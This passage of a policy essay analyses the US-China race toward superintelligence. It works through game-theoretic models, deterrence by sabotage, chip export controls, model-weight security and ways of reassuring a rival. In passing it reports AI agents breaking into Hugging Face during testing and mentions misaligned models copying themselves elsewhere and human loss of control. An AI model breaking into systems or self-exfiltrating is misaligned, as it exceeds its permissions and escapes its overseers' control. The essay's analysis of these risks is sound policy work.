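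The result depends on the assumption that teams can gain speed by neglecting safety and that only the winner's safety matters. The model also caps enmity at 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Some officials might consider a rival's victory worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

*The Manhattan Trap* treats the race as a Stag Hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. In its illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The trust threshold is then only 1/9, meaning that a state has a higher expected payoff from holding back if it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that the other will do the same.

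That low threshold comes from the assumption that even a lone winner gains little. According to the paper, a race to superintelligence would risk war, loss of control, and the end of liberal democracy in the winning country, where a few people would control an overwhelmingly powerful system. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would be 0.5. If it were worth more than 10, the race would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and trust would not help.

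The paper also gives a case where a government that cares only about survival would still race. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it should race. But part of that 20 per cent may come from China's fear of an American project, so a promise of mutual restraint could bring the figure below 10 per cent.

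### When shared danger restrains a race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium could be in each country's own interest. In its model, each of two countries either races or pauses. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, but a win by a pausing country is safe. Because a country can win while pausing, a pause here is more like slow, careful development than a ban. *C* is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

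For two equally capable countries, the paper's formulas give these thresholds.

| Assumption | Each pauses if the other does, once *C* is above | Each pauses even if the other races, once *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, and capability largely decides who wins | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, but luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, and capability largely decides who wins | 0.8 | 5.9 |

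Below the lower threshold, both countries race. Between the two thresholds, both would prefer to pause, but each needs to trust the other to pause too. Above the higher threshold, both would pause even without trust. A smaller prize for the winner makes a pause easier to reach, and so does uncertainty about who will win, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage.

Roussel and his co-authors argue that governments increasingly see *C* as high. Their evidence is mostly American polls, expert letters, Western government action and the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed. This evidence is weaker for Beijing, which must also see *C* as high for a moratorium to last.

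*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race to deploy AI in which a larger potential catastrophe does not restrain either country. A safe system is worth *V* to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other, and costs *I* to build. The system is safe with probability *π*, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that does *D* in harm to each country. The leader can expect *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower can expect −(1 − *π*)*D*. The advantage of leading over following is therefore *πV* − *I*, which does not depend on *D*. Both countries may then rush to deploy a system even though each expects the result to be worse than if nobody had built one.

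The models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about what restraint achieves. Roussel and his co-authors assume that a country can lower the risk of catastrophe by pausing, but Tan assumes that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. In the worked example, Tan's assumption means that the United States suffers *R* under restraint too, so *R* cancels out and pressure is the better choice whenever *p* is above 10/80, or 0.125. The claim that China will race regardless is therefore one of the most important in the debate, because much of the safety argument against pressure fails if it is true.

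Tan contrasts his model with one from the RAND Corporation, in which cooperation can be stable before a race begins if misalignment would do enough harm. Each model could be right about a different stage. Early on, each government may still be able to influence whether the other races, but in the last weeks before deployment it may not.

Mistrust of the rival's safety gives a government more reason to go first. If ruin counts as a loss of 100, and a government thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 per cent, it gains an extra 20 by going first. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium", and it has much the same effect as *Q*. Washington and Beijing could each believe that it was the safer developer, though at least one of them would be wrong.

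### Sabotage as a deterrent

An article for the Lowy Institute uses the same reasoning to dismiss the hope that "deterrence will save us". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think deterrence could work if each country threatened to sabotage the other's attempt to build superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks their argument into three steps and gives his own estimate of each:

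1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
2. If so, China delays the American project by at least six months, through anything from cyberattacks to missile strikes (about 60 per cent).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 per cent. The estimates are one person's judgements, and changing each by up to ten percentage points can move the result to between 15 and 39 per cent.

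There are good arguments on both sides of each step. China might not expect to lose its power, because even superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon. It might also prefer to copy American systems instead of attacking the data centres that run them. No clear event marks when an AI project becomes intolerable, so Washington could advance gradually. But an attacker can also start small, using cyberattacks to show how seriously it takes the matter before considering anything worse.

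Delaney's argument rests on China's fear of losing its independence, so even a China that only wanted to be safe would have strong reason to attack. The harm from needless pressure could therefore be much greater than 10. If *S* were 50, the threshold in the worked example would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. But a threat of sabotage that persuaded both countries to slow down would also reduce *R*.

### Whether a large American lead buys time for safety

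The strongest objection to the case for restraint is that pressure may not make misalignment more likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A United States far ahead could slow down at the most dangerous stage, spend the time on safety and still finish first. If so, *R* might be zero, and the threshold in the worked example would fall to 0.125. *R* could even be negative, in which case pressure would make everyone safer.

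A model by Armstrong and colleagues provides some support for it. In the model, when every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.6. If pressure raises the lead to 0.6 and enmity to 0.8, safety improves to 0.75. But if enmity rises to 0.8 and the lead only to 0.4, safety falls to 0.5. Pressure improves safety only if it raises the lead by a larger proportion than enmity.

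In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a large lead is also better than a small one. Suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the winner takes all, and capability largely decides who wins.

| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | Both pause if they trust each other, or both race | 0% or 15% |
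| 88% | The leader pauses and the other races | 6% |
| 99% | The leader pauses and the other races | 0.4% |

A lead is much safer than a close race between countries that don't trust each other. A mutual pause between equals is safer still, if they can arrange one. In both of the table's lopsided cases, the country behind keeps racing because caution would eliminate its already small chance of winning.

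People behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. A laboratory game is a weak guide to how the Politburo would behave, but it is a reason to doubt that China would become more careful as it fell further behind. If China were careless, it would do little damage only if it were too far behind to build a dangerous system first.

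A lead over China is also of little use if American companies are racing one another. In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, the lead that matters is over the second-best team, which may well be American. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three competing companies as they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, companies that race get there in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule limiting how much computing power they all use to make AI more capable lengthens the time to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1 per cent.

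These numbers are illustrative, and several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan models companies rather than governments, but the model still shows why one company that slows down achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. The US government has no such rule. In September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

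Extra time reduces risk only if researchers can use it well. In Gan's model, each month of delay lets them learn more about safety but also adds a month of exposure to existing dangerous systems. A year of safety research cuts the danger from later systems to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If researchers learned nothing, delay could only prolong the exposure.

Other objections are that the United States might not keep a lead, or might not use it to improve safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that Aschenbrenner assumed China would not start a war to stop the American project, and that Washington would make safety a priority, which the Trump administration has shown little sign of doing. The paper also mentions analysts who think spying could quickly wipe out a lead. If American pressure also pushed China into racing, as the paper warns it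 might, trying to widen the lead could narrow it.

*The Manhattan Trap* finds a conflict within the argument for an American lead. China might tolerate an American project if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare. If China thought it was certain to lose, it would have more reason to attack. The paper also argues that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage only if AI were improving extremely fast, and that a few months' lead would then be least likely to be long enough to solve the control problem.

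A lead makes AI safer if it is large and secure, if American companies slow down together, and if China neither attacks nor gets close enough for its own haste to matter. David Sacks estimated America's lead at six to nine months. On Gan's figures, that much extra safety research would cut the danger from later systems to between 46 and 60 per cent of what it would otherwise be. This would be a substantial gain, but it would use up the whole estimated lead.

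## Policies that hold up when the rival's intentions respond

The calculations for and against pressure depend on numbers that nobody has measured, such as the chance that China is expansionist. An official who doesn't trust her own estimates can look for a robust policy, meaning one whose results would be tolerable in each of three cases:

1. China is expansionist.
2. China seeks security.
3. China's conduct depends on what the United States does.

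A result counts as tolerable here if the United States can still defend itself, can still change course, and has not made human loss of control over AI much more likely. The third case, in which China's intentions respond to American policy, can be true along with either of the others. It needs its own test because a policy can fit China's current intentions and still make China more dangerous later.

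A robust policy is rarely the best one in any single case. Fist, Khan and colleagues accept a similar trade-off in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They look for measures that a government would not much regret if it were wrong about how fast AI is improving.

### Reassuring a rival without trusting it

Jervis recommended this kind of policy in his 1976 book. He thought a state should choose policies that bring benefits if its image of the rival is right and do only tolerable harm if the image is wrong. His example was buying weapons that are good for deterrence but less useful for aggression.

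The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out how to begin when neither side trusts the other. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed a series of small concessions:

1. A state announces a concession in advance, explains that it is meant to reduce tension, and invites the rival to do something similar.
2. It makes the concession on schedule, in a form that the rival can check, even if the rival has promised nothing.
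3. If the rival responds in kind, the next concession is larger.
4. If the rival takes advantage, the state retaliates just enough to restore its position, and later tries again.

The state keeps enough force to defend itself throughout. President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he said the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Washington, Moscow and London signed a partial test ban that August. This is encouraging, but the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers eight months before his announcement, and they had been negotiating a ban for years.

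Washington could promise to add no Chinese companies to the Entity List for three months and ask Beijing to publish safety tests of China's most advanced AI models. If Beijing did nothing, Washington would have lost very little.

Andrew Kydd's work on costly signals helps explain which concessions would be convincing. Suppose either type of state gains 5 from being trusted. A concession that loses a security-seeking state 3 and an expansionist state 8 is informative, because only the security-seeking state comes out ahead by making it. If the losses are 3 and 4, both types will make the concession and the rival learns nothing. If they are 6 and 9, neither type will make it.

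Chip sales are a poor signal by this standard. RANE (2025) describes a deal in which Nvidia and AMD agreed to give Washington 15 per cent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China. An American government that wanted to contain China might also want this revenue. Admitting foreign inspectors to American AI companies would be more convincing, because a government that planned to break its promises would have the most to lose from inspections.

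Charles Glaser's work suggests favoring defensive means, which protect a state without making its rival less able to protect itself. They are especially useful against his mixed type, a state driven by both ambition and fear, because they frustrate the ambition without adding to the fear. For example, protecting American power grids from AI-run cyber-attacks would not make China less able to defend itself. But a missile defense such as Golden Dome can threaten a rival if it might stop the rival from retaliating.

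### Five policies tested

The table applies the test to five choices open to Washington. The entries are judgements, and some depend on details Washington has not settled.

| Policy | If China is expansionist | If China seeks security | If China's conduct depends on America's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad chip denial with race rhetoric | Good: it has less computing power | Bad: it feels threatened and may hurry | Bad: it may become more hostile |
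| Narrow chip denial with a stated purpose and end condition | Fair: it still gets some useful chips | Fair: it resents the limits but knows what they are | Good, if it believes the end condition |
| Security of model weights | Good: it can steal less | Good: it loses nothing of its own | Good: it has little to react to |
| Chips traded for concessions | Bad: it gains power and may ask for more | Fair: both sides can gain if it wants the chips | Mixed: it may learn that safety pays, or that threats do |
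| Unilateral slowing | Risky: it may catch up | Good: it has less reason to hurry | Mixed: it may slow down too, or see weakness |

Broad chip denial works best against an expansionist China. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate that access to advanced chips and chip-making tools is the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

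A security-seeking China would see the same policy as an attack on its economy. It would also take talk of a race as a sign that nothing it did could bring relief. If China's conduct depends on America's, this could strengthen the officials in Beijing who most want to move fast, though there is little evidence that it has. The rhetoric is the easiest part to drop, because dropping it would not give China any more chips. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi supports export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing is unlikely to lead to good outcomes.

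Under narrow denial, Washington would keep the best chips from China's armed forces and largest training projects, and would say what China must do for the controls to end. An expansionist China would still get some useful chips and might only pretend to comply. A security-seeking China would resent the controls but could plan around them. If China's conduct responds to America's, stating how the controls could end would give China a reason to be more careful, which the present controls don't.

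*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) proposes that chip rules pursue a measurable goal, keeping America's total computing power ahead of China's. The current rules focus on keeping China's chips a generation behind. But the proposed goal has no end point, and Beijing might conclude that Washington meant to keep it behind forever. Washington could set one by offering to relax the controls if China enforced safety tests on its most advanced models and let outsiders check the results.

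Securing model weights works well in all three cases. Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the finished system without paying to train it, and preventing that theft doesn't deprive China of anything it built itself. Good security also keeps dangerous models from criminals and makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. Beijing might still worry if the security measures also hid how far ahead the Americans were.

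However, better security would not stop China from learning from American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies closely. Stealing weights is only one way to follow them. Chinese developers also train on the output of American models and use methods that American companies have already shown to work.

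Restricting who may use a model is a more provocative policy. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* reports that in June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order lasted about 18 days, and one start-up moved all its traffic to China's DeepSeek. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) describes similar moves in China, where the authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models.

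Trading chips for concessions is dangerous with an expansionist China, because the chips keep working after China breaks its promise. Chris McGuire, quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*, warned that H200 sales would triple the computing power China added in the following year. RANE expected chip concessions to embolden Beijing to seek looser controls. The Carnegie Endowment thought the sales would do much less harm if Washington limited the number of chips sold and used each shipment as leverage.

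A deal that offers chips to a security-seeking China could benefit both sides, but only if Beijing wants the chips. According to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, by May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but no chips had shipped. AlterNet reports that the companies had held off buying them, following guidance from Beijing.

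If China's conduct responds to America's, it matters what Washington gets in return for chips. Trading them for better safety testing would reward safety, whereas trading them for rare earths would teach Beijing that cutting off minerals works. Washington's allies would also draw conclusions. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) reports that policymakers already worry about American pressure to hand over technology.

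Unilateral slowing is the hardest to judge, because its risks depend on the size of the American lead. ChinaTalk considers two versions. If the United States limited its companies' computing power or their use of AI to do AI research, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. If the companies kept building models but released them later, the lead might hold or grow, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from.

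Delaying releases is therefore the safer choice if China is expansionist, but it does less to reduce the risk from misalignment. A company that delays a release still has to test its models, and models can cause harm during tests, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Estimates of America's lead also vary. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that America's advantage in computing power was worth one to two years, so safety rules would slow America too little to decide the race. David Sacks's estimate of six to nine months leaves much less room for such delays.

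A security-seeking China would have less to fear if the United States slowed its AI development. If China's conduct responds to America's, China might slow down too, or it might conclude that the Americans had lost their resolve. Slowing is likely to be tolerable in all three cases only if Washington does it in small, reversible steps, as Osgood advised.

### Recent proposals and their critics

Jake Sullivan thinks the two countries should compete hard and hold regular senior talks about AI risk. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, recalls that the single sentence on AI and nuclear weapons in 2024 took more than a year to negotiate. Like Dodge and Hochberg, he thinks AI is harder to verify than nuclear weapons and harder to divide into civilian and military uses. He gives three other reasons why talks will be difficult:

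- Some of the danger comes from terrorists or from misaligned AI rather than from states.
- Competing private companies build American AI, so more people have to be involved in the talks.
- Experts disagree widely about how fast AI will improve.

Talks easily pass the test because they have little downside even if China is expansionist. But Sullivan does not answer a question that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raises in KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026): if Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

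An article in Townhall argues that the United States and China can cooperate on dangerous AI systems without trusting each other, because such a system from either country would threaten both. It also claims that the 2024 talks in Geneva produced nothing because the Americans had no leverage. This is doubtful, since Washington had tightened its chip controls seven months earlier.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University applies Herz's security dilemma to AI in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025). Xiao asks each country to define the areas where it can't cooperate and then to stop enlarging them, which resembles narrow denial. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recommends starting with the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, naming officials to contact in an emergency, and avoiding new sanctions just before talks. It also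 criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda.

Washington ignored the advice about timing when it announced its controls on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen summit. Xi still raised AI risk there, so a badly timed restriction doesn't always prevent discussion of it. A larger problem with the advice is that neither article recommends that China separate its civilian AI industry from its armed forces. Without that separation, Washington would find it hard to narrow its controls safely.

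Dario Amodei pairs a slowdown with chip controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that AI companies admit outside evaluators, and that democracies agree on limits to the pace of AI and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that he also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", the phrase Sullivan used in 2022. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated that Washington should seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

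The case for the pairing is much like Aschenbrenner's, that a large lead leaves room to slow down. The main objection is that a lead "as large as possible" has no limit that could reassure Beijing. Critics have put this in several ways:

- Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage.
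- A reader's letter, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argues that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger".
- Kendra Schaefer, on Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

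Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Xiao Qian has also pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. This is a reason to examine Amodei's argument closely, but it doesn't refute it. Some parts of his plan are more robust than others. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for China, which is tolerable whatever China wants. An unlimited lead has the same weakness as broad chip denial.

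In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib start from the idea that a close race is a reason to stop racing. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a lead of nine and a half miles might sensibly run, but two runners on the starting line would do better to call the race off. The argument still works if each further step ahead is worth more than the last, because a step is then worth least when the runners are level.

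One proposal is a joint American and Chinese AI laboratory, with two chief executives and equal control, so that both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time. Each would need to be sure that the other had no better system in secret, but the plan's proponents think inspectors could concentrate on the best models, which need large and conspicuous data centres. The plan suits two security-seeking states, but it would be a serious risk if China were expansionist, because Beijing could acquire all the laboratory's knowledge and then leave.

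Goldstein and Salib's later proposal, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), relies more on pressure. They argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington should threaten to throttle China's AI unless Beijing accepts a deal that binds both countries. Unlike the present chip controls, this threat would let China avoid punishment by cooperating. It would fail if Beijing believed Washington would carry it out anyway.

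Some analysts expect little agreement of any kind. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China is closing the gap in AI models and adding electricity supply much faster than America, so a slowdown now would limit China just as its advantages begin to show. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about releasing open models, but she expects Beijing to share little about the incident, as it did with Covid-19.

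Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that traditional arms control doesn't suit AGI. Contributors Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks. If this worked, it would restore one of Jervis's two conditions for escaping the security dilemma. Kreps doubts that slowing down is desirable, because a long period of uncertainty about AGI might cause more miscalculation than a fast and open race.

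The pessimists may well be right about treaties, but their argument matters less for policies that don't need China's agreement, such as securing model weights or letting evaluators into American companies.

### How Washington could track its own effect

A government that wants to know whether its policy is making China more hostile has to record in advance how it expects China to respond. In his 1968 article on misperception, Jervis advised decision-makers to state their beliefs and predictions explicitly, and to decide before events occur what evidence would count for or against them.

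Suppose that, before the November 2026 chip rule, an official had estimated the chance of several events within six months, both with the rule and without it. The figures here are invented.

| Event within six months | With the rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing suspends the AI dialogue | 25% | 10% |
| Beijing brings back the minerals ban | 30% | 15% |
| Chinese regulators finish the safety standard for AI agents | 50% | 50% |

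The difference between the two columns is the effect she expects the rule to have. Here, she thinks it will harm relations but not Chinese safety rules. Only the first column can be checked, because Washington did issue the rule. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated chance and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Her 25 per cent would score 0.56 if Beijing suspended the dialogue and 0.06 if it didn't. One score means little, but after twenty moves officials would know who tends to underestimate China's reactions.

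She should also write down how likely each type of China is to react in each way, so that she can't later present a reaction she expected from both types as proof of hostility.

Officials could also agree in advance on what would change their minds. Someone who believes that China will race regardless might promise to reconsider if Chinese regulators delayed a leading model because it failed a safety test. Someone who believes that China seeks security might promise to reconsider if each relaxation of the controls led to a larger demand. Beijing could stage gestures if it learned what was on the list, so the list should contain actions that are hard to fake.

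Without such a list, even missing evidence can seem to confirm a belief. In 1976 the CIA let Team B, a panel of outside experts known for their pessimistic view of Moscow, reassess Soviet intentions. The panel found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a way to track submarines without using sound, yet suggested it might already have done so.

Team B also shows why analysts should be separate from advocates. Jervis warned against letting officials' careers and identities depend on one image of a rival. The officials who wrote the November rule are badly placed to judge whether it backfired, and so are the diplomats who want the talks to succeed. Intelligence analysts with no part in the rule or the talks could score the forecasts, though a president can still ignore their findings.

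Spacing out moves such as the tariffs and the H20 ban of April 2025 would make their effects easier to separate, but officials won't always be able to wait.

### Whether American politics can sustain a careful signal

These policies may demand too much of Washington. The Trump administration has changed its chip policy several times. Phenomenal World (2025) quotes a letter in which security experts and former Trump officials called the 2025 relaxation of chip controls "a strategic misstep". Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that the administration's deal-making contradicts its promise of strict controls. AI Central argues that the administration's coalition-building, trade enforcement and talks with Beijing conflict with one another. Chinese officials could draw very different conclusions about America's intentions from this record.

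The objection is strongest against narrow denial and trading chips for concessions, because both depend on Beijing believing what Washington says it will do. An end condition is particularly hard to make credible. In 1974 Congress passed the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which denied normal trade terms to the Soviet Union until it let its citizens emigrate freely. Russia had met the condition by the mid-1990s, but Congress kept applying the law to it until 2012. Chinese officials could reasonably expect similar treatment.

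Congress could make an end condition more believable by having the controls expire every two years unless it votes to renew them. Hawks would object that Beijing might wait for a distracted Congress to let them lapse. Doves might reply that Congress would renew them every time, since few members want to look soft on China.

Other policies need much less consistency. Better security for model weights works even if Beijing misunderstands the reason for it, and a law requiring American companies to test their models doesn't depend on how a president describes China. Race rhetoric, by contrast, is easy for politicians to keep up and hard for Beijing to ignore. If Washington can't signal carefully, it has more reason to choose policies that work without careful signals.
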